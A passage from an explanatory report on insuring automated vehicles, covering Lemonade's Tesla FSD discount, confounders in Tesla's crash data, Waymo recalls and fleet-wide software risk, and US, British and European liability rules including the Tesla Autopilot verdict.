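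Both accounts can be true if Lemonade ran its own analysis on Tesla's data, which seems the most likely explanation. Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount* notes that outside insurers could not get this vehicle data before the collaboration. Without it, Lemonade could not have separated past claims from miles driven by the software and miles driven by a human, so it probably had little claims experience of its own with FSD when it set the price. Recamara, in *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*, also describes the discount as based on Lemonade's interpretation of Tesla's safety data.

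The discount is therefore weak independent evidence that FSD is safe. Anyone who cites Tesla's crash figures and then Lemonade's price as confirmation is probably counting the same data twice. The price does show that a company looked at the data and was willing to risk its own money on them. But Lemonade also wants to grow, which may lead it to accept a risk that a more cautious insurer would refuse.

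Shai Wininger, Lemonade's co-founder and president, said at the launch that the 50% is the improvement in "you as a driver using this technology", not a measure of the technology driving by itself. An insurer could not apply that figure to a Tesla with no one in the driver's seat.

### Why Tesla's own discount is smaller

Tesla also sells car insurance. When Lemonade's product appeared, Electrek compared the two and found that Tesla's discount was at most 10% and applied only to some types of cover. Customers qualified once FSD drove 1% of their miles and got the full discount at 50%. Tesla offered the discount in Arizona and Texas.

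Tesla's discount comes off the price of the eligible cover, whether the person or the software drove, while Lemonade's comes off the mileage charge for software miles only. The two percentages therefore can't be compared directly, as Electrek does when it calls Lemonade's discount five times bigger. On the $100 bill above, a heavy user with 70% of their miles on FSD saves $21 under Lemonade's formula, about twice the $10 maximum under Tesla's. At 50% of miles, the savings are $15 under Lemonade's formula and up to $10 under Tesla's.

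Electrek finds the remaining gap telling because Tesla advertises FSD as many times safer than human drivers. Tesla has more data on FSD than anyone, and if it fully believed its safety claims, it could afford a larger discount. But the gap could also have more ordinary causes. Tesla's insurance arm already adjusts premiums monthly based on driving habits such as hard braking and following distance, and Tesla says average drivers pay 20% to 40% less than with competitors. A lower starting price leaves less room for a discount. Some kinds of cover, such as theft, also have little to do with who is driving.

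Lemonade's desire to win customers probably explains part of the gap too. Its chief executive, Daniel Schreiber, told investors on the July call that the company could accept thinner margins in car insurance to attract them, because its costs are lower. But Lemonade spends 7% of premiums on handling car claims, against an industry average of about 9%, and that difference is too small to fund much of a 50% discount. Either FSD cuts claims by about half, or Lemonade is paying for part of the discount itself.

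### How the mix of roads can mislead

Drivers tend to switch FSD on where driving is easy, and this can make it look safer than it is. Suppose that crashes happen once per million miles on highways and 4 times per million miles in cities, whoever is driving. FSD does 80% of its miles on highways, while people driving by hand do 40% of theirs there. The overall rates are

FSD: (0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 4) = 1.6 crashes per million miles

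H: (0.4 × 1) + (0.6 × 4) = 2.8 crashes per million miles

FSD appears to have 43% fewer crashes, although by construction it makes no difference at all.

An insurer that gave a discount on this basis would lose money, and the loss would be easy to overlook. Suppose a customer drives 400 highway miles and 600 city miles a month, and uses FSD for all the highway miles. Their mileage charge falls from $60 to $48, though their risk has not changed. The software miles may even look profitable, since claims on them are rare. The loss comes from the human miles, which are now all in the city, while the insurer still prices them for an average mix of roads.

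Tesla publishes crash rates for each class of road, which is a good reply to the basic objection. The figures below are for North America from January to October 2025. They compare FSD with people driving Teslas that have automatic emergency braking and similar safety features. They count major collisions, which are those that set off an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset.

| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles | Difference |
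|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector (busier town streets) | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% lower |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 61% lower |

The bottom row overstates FSD's advantage because FSD and the manual drivers covered different mixes of roads. If the manual drivers had covered the same mix as FSD, they would have had about 753 major collisions over FSD's 1.9 billion miles. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer. The difference in roads therefore accounts for 12 of the 61 percentage points.

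This is close to Lemonade's discount, and the comparison also suits an insurer, because a Lemonade customer drives the same modern Tesla with and without the software. Tesla also reports larger reductions, of 71% to 90%, but these are relative to its older cars without active safety features, so they are of little use here.

Minor collisions fell by similar amounts, 48% to 59% depending on the road. Both groups had about one major collision for every three minor ones, so FSD crashes do not look more severe. Half as many crashes should therefore mean roughly half the cost. But Tesla counts a minor collision only if it changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. A scrape against a pillar would not be counted, but it can still lead to an expensive claim. Recamara cites an average of $4,149 a year to insure a Tesla, compared with $2,513 for all vehicles, and attributes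 the difference mainly to repairs.

The highway figure is less certain than the table suggests. Lemonade's product page attributes different reductions to Tesla: 52% overall, 63% off highways and only 14% on them. Different periods, hardware or definitions of a crash could explain the gap between 14% and the table's 45%. A discount based on the page's figures would be small on highways, where FSD does most of its driving, and larger in town.

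### What road class leaves out

Tesla acknowledges that its figures show an association and do not prove that FSD causes the reduction. Within each class of road, it does not adjust for weather, time of day, traffic or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers avoid using FSD in heavy rain, for example, manual driving looks worse in the comparison because it includes more of the worst conditions.

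If people did a fifth of their manual driving in rain and never used FSD in it, driving in rain would have to be six times as dangerous as driving in the dry for rain alone to make FSD look twice as safe as manual driving. That is hard to believe, but a combination of smaller effects is more plausible because they multiply. If weather, time of day and the choice of driver each made FSD look 20% safer, their combined effect would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. There is no evidence that the effects are this large, but Tesla's data cannot rule it out.

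In March 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, stepped up an investigation of about 3.2 million Teslas. Recamara reports that FSD may not have detected that glare or something in the air was blocking its cameras, or warned the driver, until just before a crash. If so, the benefit of FSD may be smallest in poor visibility, which the published rates do not separate out.

Tesla's European tests record the weather, but they are too small to show whether supervised FSD is safer than manual driving. Tesla's engineers drove about 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to FSD. At the American rate for manually driven Teslas, ordinary owners would have had about 1.6 major or minor collisions over that distance, with about a one in five chance of having none.

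Takeovers also make it hard to decide who was driving. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, during which a car at 60 mph travels 440 feet. This is sensible, because a crash still counts if the software switches off at the last moment. But if a driver takes over eight seconds before a crash to escape a situation FSD created, the crash is recorded as manual driving. The rule can also count a crash against FSD when a driver switches it off and then makes their own mistake. Tesla spent several months checking the data with the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, including which crashes belonged to which mode. That makes simple miscounting less likely, but the FSD count still leaves out crashes that happen more than five seconds after a takeover.

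The reduction may also depend on who chooses to use FSD, and when. Tesla sorts its data by road, period and type of control, but not by the driver's age or record. If careful drivers use FSD more, some of the reduction comes from their driving rather than from FSD. If people switch it on when they are tired, the data would understate the reduction. The cars may differ as well, since Tesla limits the FSD group to cars with Hardware 4 but describes the manual group only by its safety features.

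Lemonade's data could give a better answer than Tesla's dossier, because Lemonade knows each customer's age, record and claims. It would not need an enormous number of customers. If 10,000 customers each used FSD for 700 miles a month, they would drive 84 million miles with it in a year. At Tesla's rates, they would have about 67 major or minor collisions. If FSD cut collisions by only 30%, they would have about 94, a difference unlikely to arise by chance.

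The safest comparison would compare each FSD customer's total claims, on human and software miles together, with those of similar Tesla owners who do not use FSD. Drivers who take over early or prefer to use FSD on easy roads can shift crashes from software miles to human miles, but Lemonade's total claims still include those crashes.

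## What changes when every vehicle runs the same software?

Waymo and Tesla have both replaced the software behind their safety records and will keep replacing it. A new release changes how a whole fleet drives within weeks, whereas a taxi company that hires a hundred new drivers still has its existing drivers on the road. A single mistake in a release can cause claims from thousands of cars.

### A new release and an old record

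In September 2025 most of Waymo's fleet received a release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes caused a car that had stopped for a school bus to drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the regulator NHTSA, traces the behaviour to that release, so an insurer could not have found the fault in data from earlier miles.

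The Bayesian estimate for Waymo's injury claims, 20% of the human rate, came from (4 + 2) ÷ (4 + 26), where the 2 and the 26 are Waymo's record. If a new release leaves that record with only a fraction w of its weight, the estimate becomes

(4 + 2w) ÷ (4 + 26w)

Suppose a major release cuts the weight of the past record to a quarter. The estimate then becomes (4 + 0.5) ÷ (4 + 6.5), or 43%, so the fair price more than doubles even though nothing has gone wrong. The table applies this calculation to the fleet that drives 5 million miles a year.

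| Weight left on the old record | Estimate as a share of the human rate | Expected injury claims per year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20% | $31,000 |
| One half | 29% | $45,000 |
| One quarter | 43% | $66,000 |
| One tenth | 64% | $98,000 |
| None | 100% | $154,000 |

The choice of a quarter is a judgment, and an operator would dispute both the number and the method. Giving the old record less weight moves the estimate back towards the human rate, as if an unknown company had written the new release. Usually the same engineers wrote it by modifying the last one. An underwriter who accepts this argument can instead scale down all the evidence, including the prior, which gives 1.5 ÷ 7.5. The estimate is still 20%, but its standard deviation doubles from about 8 percentage points to 16. The premium then rises only through the loading.

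The milder treatment seems right for routine releases. Even the school-bus fault led to 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so a liability insurer had nothing to pay. However, two months without a collision is weak evidence when the fault could cause a collision with a child.

A large fleet can rebuild its record quickly. Replacing the lost three-quarters takes about 19 million miles at the same claim rate. Waymo drives that far in less than two months at its average pace since the Swiss Re study, though late injury claims take longer to arrive. The 5-million-mile fleet would need almost four years, and its software would probably change several times before then. A small operator that updates often may never earn much of a discount from its own claims.

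### New roads and new cities

Driving on a new kind of road can make a fleet's claims record a weaker guide to future risk, more so than a software update does. Waymo's cars had driven no driverless freeway miles when Swiss Re counted their claims. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), freeway rides began in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025.

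An insurer could price city and freeway miles separately. Suppose a fifth of the miles move to freeways, and the insurer charges the full human rate there until it has evidence. If human drivers had the same claim rate on both kinds of road, the average would be

(0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 100%) = 36%

That is probably too cautious, since much of what the software does in a city also works on a freeway, but some of it failed there. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving, wrote software that recognised construction zones better and slowed down in them, and installed it on every driverless car by 29 June.

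Similar incidents followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market, the second time that year it had halted them in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

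Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, so an insurer that looked only at claims would have seen no problem. But a car driving at speed among road workers could cause a very large claim. Events like these should probably raise the price of cover for severe injuries more than cover for dents.

New cities also bring conditions that a record built mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco barely covers, such as flooded Texas roads. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes unfamiliar situations as a recurring problem in the company's spread to 15 cities.

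### Writing change into the contract

An underwriter can adjust the price for a software change only after learning about it, and public notices arrive late. In Waymo's school-bus recall, the first known event took place on 22 September 2025. Waymo submitted the recall report on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had updated the last affected car.

The contract has to require the operator to notify the underwriter of changes. If the operator had to report every minor software release, the underwriter would soon stop reading the notices. A more useful requirement would cover new cities, new kinds of road, new hardware, and any decision to restrict driving for safety reasons.

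Waymo has opposed owing a regulator a comparable duty. In January 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises robotaxi passenger services, asked whether companies should file a new 30-day attestation after certain changes to where and how their cars operate, such as adding freeways. Waymo (2026) replied that this made sense for newcomers but not for "expansions and other incremental modifications" by experienced operators. Ten weeks later its cars began driving into the Phoenix construction zones. A 30-day attestation might not have prevented that, but for an insurer the move to freeways was clearly more than an incremental change.

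Repricing is harder than giving notice. Most contracts fix the rate for a term, often a year. With a per-mile charge, the bill varies with the distance driven, but the rate per mile stays fixed. Many US states also restrict when an insurer can raise the premium or cancel during the term, often to a short list of reasons such as a material change in the risk.

The insurer and the operator can avoid a dispute by choosing a shorter term or agreeing on a formula in advance. For example, the rate could start at 43% of the human rate after a major release and fall towards 20% as the new version builds its own record. US insurers already offer large customers retrospective rating, in which the insurer later adjusts the premium to the customer's actual claims, within an agreed minimum and maximum. This suits software that changes, but the operator bears more of its own risk.

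State rate rules add another delay. Regulators require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Some states also require insurers to get approval before using a new rate, while others let them file the rate and start charging it. California requires prior approval for most motor insurance, and a decision can take months, whereas Waymo's school-bus fix reached its whole fleet in 12 days.

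Insurers could not file a new rate for each release at that speed, but they could ask the regulator to approve a formula that uses the software version, or that version's crash record, as a rating factor. These rules matter most for products like Lemonade's, which are sold to ordinary car owners. Many states exempt large commercial customers from some rate rules, and surplus lines insurers, which cover risks that ordinary insurers decline, generally set rates without approval.

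All of this depends on knowing which software a car is running. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for property and liability actuaries, lists this among its field's data problems. It also reports that two insurance trade groups, APCIA and NAMIC, raised concerns about a draft federal bill in early 2026 because it might override state regulation and limit access to data. An insurer covering a fleet like Waymo's can solve much of the access problem by contract, because Waymo owns its cars and knows what is installed on each.

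### One fault in ten thousand cars

An insurer that covers 10,000 vehicles, each with a 2% chance of a claim in a year, expects 200 claims. How far the actual number is likely to stray from 200 depends on whether the claims are connected. The variance of the number of claims is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of vehicles, p is the chance that each has a claim, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between claims on any two vehicles. For 10,000 vehicles that each have a 2% chance of a claim, the variance is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 196, if the claims are independent (ρ = 0). The standard deviation is then 14 claims. If ρ is 0.01, the variance is about 101 times as large and the standard deviation is about 141 claims.

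Nobody comparing two cars would notice a correlation of 0.01. It matters because 10,000 cars make about 50 million pairs, and every pair adds a little to the variance. It also takes away much of the benefit of size:

| Vehicles | Expected claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.4 (70% of expected) | 2.0 (99%) |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.4 (22%) | 15 (73%) |
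| 10,000 | 200 | 14 (7%) | 141 (70%) |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 44 (2%) | 1,401 (70%) |

With correlated claims, the standard deviation never falls below about 70% of the expected number, however large the fleet.

A correlation of 0.01 could arise if the software works normally in 19 years out of 20 and a release contains a serious fault in the other. Each car has a 1.7% chance of a claim in a normal year and an 8.1% chance in a bad one. The long-run average is still 2%, but the insurer sees about 168 claims in a normal year and about 810 in a bad one. The insurer has a 77% chance of seeing no bad year in its first five. If it then sets its price from those years' claims, it will charge 16% too little.

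European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. At $20,000 a claim, the expected cost is $4 million. If the claims are independent, the one-in-200 year has about 36 more claims than expected, which requires roughly $0.7 million of capital. With the faulty release, that year has about 645 more claims than expected, which requires $12.9 million. If investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, the loading for capital rises from about 2% of the expected cost of claims to 32%.

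These figures apply to an insurer whose only business is the fleet. A company that also insures houses and shops would need less extra capital, because major software failures and severe storms would rarely happen in the same year. Reinsurers can spread the risk further, unless they also cover other insurers whose customers use the same software.

The usual limit on each accident gives little protection here, because 810 crashes count as separate accidents, each with its own limit. An insurer needs a limit on the year's total, or a clause that treats all claims from one software fault as a single event. The problem is easier to miss in private car insurance. The same learned policy may be steering the cars of all 10,000 Tesla owners an insurer covers, even though their separate contracts make the insurer seem well diversified. Cyber insurers face the same problem when one attack hits many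 customers, and insurers of businesses that all depend on a few AI model makers would face it too.

### When the cars stop

The best-documented fleet-wide failure so far caused traffic jams and, as far as the public record shows, no crashes. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. From about 5 p.m., requests far exceeded their usual volume, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

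A queue of this kind can grow very quickly once demand exceeds capacity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the staff can answer 60 requests a minute. If 50 arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 70 arrive, the queue grows by 10 a minute, and after an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request waits ten minutes for an answer. The cars shared a help desk as well as software, so an underwriter who tested one car at one dark signal would have found nothing wrong.

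Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a stoppage. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic.

In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles on the afternoon and evening of the power cut, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. It also said that a stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency says its records undercount the problem, and also that it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those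 of the power cut.

Most of the 1,593 stops would have cost a liability insurer nothing. The operator lost fares, and the city and other road users bore most of the remaining losses. The delayed ambulance is the exception, because a patient harmed by such a delay could bring a large claim.

Other shared causes have stopped cars. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymos ran out of charge in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 and blocked traffic. A "system failure" stopped at least 100 Baidu robotaxis in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

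The Wuhan outage also shows how a stopping fault can lead to crashes. Police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of vehicles that had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Where a car stops therefore matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has pushed for a minimum standard for the safe state a car must reach when it cannot continue. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve the Level 4 label. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another in San Francisco, which is hard to resolve if the operator's system handles each car separately.

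Regulators can spread the loss to companies whose cars were working. China suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles after the Wuhan outage, and Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) names Pony AI and WeRide among the companies affected. An insurer that covered lost revenue from such a suspension could receive claims at the same time from customers with entirely different software.

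### One repair for every car

Losses from faults that cause crashes usually accumulate more slowly than losses from faults that stop cars. Each Waymo with the school-bus fault could do harm only when it met a school bus. The number of claims therefore depends on how long the operator takes to find and repair the fault, and shared software makes the repair much faster. A taxi company cannot correct a bad habit in 3,000 drivers in 12 days, and its next recruit may have the same habit.

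Fixing the fault sooner would reduce the capital needed in the earlier example. The bad year had about 642 extra claims because the fault lasted all year. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known school-bus event to the last update. A fault lasting eight weeks would add only about 99 claims, reducing the standard deviation from 141 claims to about 25 and the capital from $12.9 million to about $2.3 million.

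Waymo's recent recalls show how widely its faults spread and how it dealt with them. Its recalls rarely require taking cars to a garage, because Waymo owns the cars and can change their software or restrict where they drive.

| Fault | Vehicles | Events described | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software on all cars by 17 November 2025 |
| Entering flooded, faster roads | 3,791 | 1 car, 20 April 2026 | Driving restrictions the same day |
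| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 cars, April and May 2026 | New software on all cars by 29 June 2026 |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents, October and November 2026 | Freeway driving halted, final fix still in development |
| Misjudging police directions at junctions | 4,488 | 1 collision | New software completed 6 November 2026 |

In the last case, the car followed an officer's directions until something briefly obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This is the only recall in the table that followed a reported collision.

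A fast repair helps only if it works. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the school-bus fix was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The closed-lane incidents followed the June construction-zone software within months. An inadequate fix reaches every car as quickly as a good one, and the school-bus fault also arrived in an update. An underwriter should probably assume that a fault will last somewhere between eight weeks and a year.

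A crash investigation can continue after the car has been repaired. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened inquiries after a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. If investigators trace a crash like that to the software, the finding may apply to every car that runs it.

Operators can often restrict driving faster than they can repair the software. After the flooded-road event, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls for all 3,791 cars within the day, while the final remedy was still in development, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Local emergency officials in California can also restrict driving by declaring a temporary zone that automated vehicles must leave and may not enter, under rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize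 Trucks and Transit*. An insurer could likewise require the operator, as a condition of cover, to stop driving in the relevant conditions within a day of a serious event. The operator would lose fares each time, so the contract would have to define a serious event precisely.

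## Who pays after a crash, and how large can the bill be?

When a person causes a crash in an ordinary car, the victim usually claims that the driver was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable person would have been. The driver's motor insurer pays, and most cases settle without a trial because lawyers on both sides have handled many similar ones. If the car was driving itself, nobody inside it was careless, so the victim has to claim against the company that ran the car, the company that built it or wrote its software, or the supplier of a faulty part.

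### From careless driver to defective product

Under product liability law, a maker must pay for harm done by a defective product. The victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. With a learned policy, that may mean hiring engineers to argue about what a better system would have done in the same situation. These experts can easily cost more than a $20,000 claim is worth, so such suits make most sense after serious injuries. The law firm Covington (2023) calls the existing system a somewhat awkward fit for fully driverless cars.

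| Who may owe the money | Usual ground | Cover that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Person driving or supervising | Careless driving or supervision | Personal motor |
| Fleet operator | Careless maintenance, remote assistance or choice of roads | Commercial motor for crashes, general liability for other injuries |
| Maker of the car or its software | Defective design, manufacture or warnings | Product liability |
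| Supplier of a sensor or other part | Defective part | The supplier's own product liability |

Clyde & Co's *Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that shifting liability from drivers to companies brings in commercial contracts with higher limits. Where the law still requires a person to supervise, the victim may sue both that person and the maker. An insurer that has paid the victim can also try to recover the money from whoever was responsible (subrogation). All this adds legal costs, which the insurer has to include in its price even if the injuries stay the same.

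Waymo appears in two rows of the table because it both runs the fleet and develops the software. If different insurers cover the two roles, each has a reason to argue that the other should pay. Some claims don't fit neatly under bad driving. Actuarial Review mentions an injury suit against Waymo over where its car stopped, blocking a bike lane.

### What American minimums do to the average claim

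In the United States, each state decides how much insurance an automated vehicle must carry. According to PYMNTS, 38 states have such rules, with minimums from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. An ordinary California driver needs only $30,000 of insurance for each person injured.

The gap affects severity, because an insurer never pays more than the limit for a claim, and a driver with little money cannot pay the rest. Suppose ten people are injured, nine with claims worth $20,000 and one with a claim worth $1 million. The insurer of drivers with minimum cover pays

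(9 × $20,000) + $30,000 = $210,000

A robotaxi insurer with a $5 million limit pays $1.18 million for the same ten injuries, 5.6 times as much. Even with 80% fewer claims, it would still pay more. These claims are invented, and the real gap is smaller because many drivers buy more than the minimum coverage. Still, an underwriter who estimates the size of claims from private-car records may charge too little to insure a robotaxi, even after judging correctly how well it drives.

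States also differ on what happens when several parties share the blame. In some, each party pays only its own share. In others, a victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, so a company found 20% at fault may have to pay everything if the other driver has no money. An insurer covering a national fleet has to set prices that account for both rules and for how local juries tend to decide.

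### Britain and Europe pay the victim first

In Great Britain, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the motor insurer pays the victim and may then claim against the maker or anyone else responsible. This rule, set by the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, spares the victim from having to sue a software company. Jon Dye, director of motor underwriting at QBE Europe, told Insurance Times that claims will go first to motor insurance whether the car is in manual or autonomous mode. The Act also lets the insurer limit what it owes an insured person who altered the software or knowingly skipped a safety-critical update.

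The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising self-driving cars. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the car drives, and the car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. The law firm HCR Law does not expect the full framework until late 2027. In the meantime, the government planned to issue permits for driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

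A British motor insurer has to price the whole claim and then estimate how much it will get back. Take a £1 million injury and a recovery effort that costs £100,000. With a 60% chance of recovering the full £1 million, the expected net cost is

£1,000,000 + £100,000 − (0.6 × £1,000,000) = £500,000

With a 20% chance of recovery, it is £900,000 (these figures are invented). That chance depends largely on data from the car, and the law firm Weightmans notes that no legislation yet sets out how, when or in what format insurers will receive it. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer who specialises in driver assistance systems, told Insurance Times (2026) that handling claims for driverless cars was "not going to work" as things stood. Until that changes, a cautious underwriter would assume few recoveries and charge a higher premium.

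Recovery is also harder when the maker and the operator are the same company. An insurer generally cannot claim against its own customer, so the insurer of a Waymo fleet in London might only be able to recover money from a parts supplier or another driver.

Germany holds the vehicle's owner strictly liable, so the victim has to show only that the damage happened while the vehicle was operating, not that anyone was at fault. The owner's insurer pays for damage caused by technical faults as well as human errors. Matthias Trüstedt defends this system on behalf of the insurer Allianz in *Liability and Safety*. When Germany adapted its law to automated driving, it kept strict liability and raised the limits, including an increase from €5 million to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident. A victim who can prove negligence may claim more than these limits.

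Germany's strict liability rule makes American claim counts a poor guide to German ones. In the IIHS study, Waymo's car was not the main contributor to 54 of 64 crashes, and an American liability insurer would pay little for most of those. A German insurer could still owe something to a pedestrian who stepped in front of the car. Insurers of human drivers in Germany face the same rule, so the fair discount for a robotaxi in Munich is probably closer to the 68% reduction IIHS found in crashes regardless of fault than to the 92% reduction Swiss Re found in injury claims.

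The European Union's new Product Liability Directive changes the second step, in which the insurer tries to recover its money. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, whether it comes with the car or is downloaded later. A maker remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. An insurer that has paid the victim can rely on the same rules.

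Motor insurers in the EU should therefore recover more, and product liability insurers should pay more. In the £1 million example, a better chance of recovery cuts the motor insurer's expected cost by up to £400,000 and raises another party's by the same amount. Great Britain is outside the EU and still relies on a 1987 law that does not clearly treat software as a product, so its motor insurers may not see the same improvement in recoveries.

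The new directive also no longer lets countries cap a maker's total liability for injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. Under the old rules, Germany had set its cap at €85 million. A product liability insurer covering thousands of cars with the same software now has to rely on the limit in its own contract to cap its losses from a shared defect.

### The verdict against Tesla

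The best-known American verdict so far concerns a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system that required the driver's supervision. On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee drove the car through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

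On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages, which pay for the harm itself, at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish, against Tesla alone. Tesla's total was $243 million, the figure given in Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). Clyde & Co's figure of $329 million includes McGee's share.

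Tesla owes nearly three times as much as the driver, although it bears only a third of the blame. An underwriter who expected the supervising driver to protect the manufacturer from liability would have been badly wrong about this case. Even without the punitive damages, Tesla would owe $43 million for one crash.

Insurers need to price punitive damages separately. Florida, like several other states, does not let a company insure against punitive damages for its own misconduct, so an ordinary product liability insurer would have faced the $43 million, not the $243 million. The distinction matters little to the insurance market in this case, because Tesla has told investors that it generally self-insures against product liability claims over its vehicles.

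In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of those three states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages. If that means three times Tesla's share of those damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

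Other supporters of Tesla object to different parts of the verdict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. APCIA, the insurers' trade association, joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The coalition also opposes any duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Insurers have an interest in smaller verdicts, but the argument about industry standards may matter more to them in the long run. If a car can be defective for lacking a safeguard that most competitors also lack, an underwriter cannot rely on the industry norm to judge whether a customer is protected from liability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as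 pending, and its latest entry on the case is from July 2026.

### Can larger claims cancel out safer driving?

An underwriter warned in Insurance Business in October 2026 that safer roads may not cut losses in US courts because of "nuclear verdicts", an industry term for jury awards of $10 million or more. An Insurtech Magazine article had similarly argued in 2023 that driverless cars should crash less often and at lower speeds, but that the rare crash that still injures or kills someone makes headlines, and the operator may face an enormous award.

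Whether the warning is right depends on two numbers. Relative to human drivers, the pure premium is

(1 − fall in frequency) × (cost of the average claim ÷ cost of the average human claim)

If claim frequency falls by 80% but the average claim costs four times as much, the pure premium is 0.2 × 4 = 80% of that for human drivers. If the average claim costs five times as much, there is no saving. With the 92% fall in injury claims in the Swiss Re study, the average claim would have to cost more than 12 times as much to cancel the saving.

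A single verdict can cost far more per mile than these averages. A $100 million award spread over 200 million miles costs 50 cents a mile, compared with 4 cents for the example fleet's whole pure premium. The same award would cost 1.5 cents a mile over the 6.5 billion miles that Tesla owners have driven with FSD, but $20 a mile over one year for a fleet that drives 5 million miles a year.

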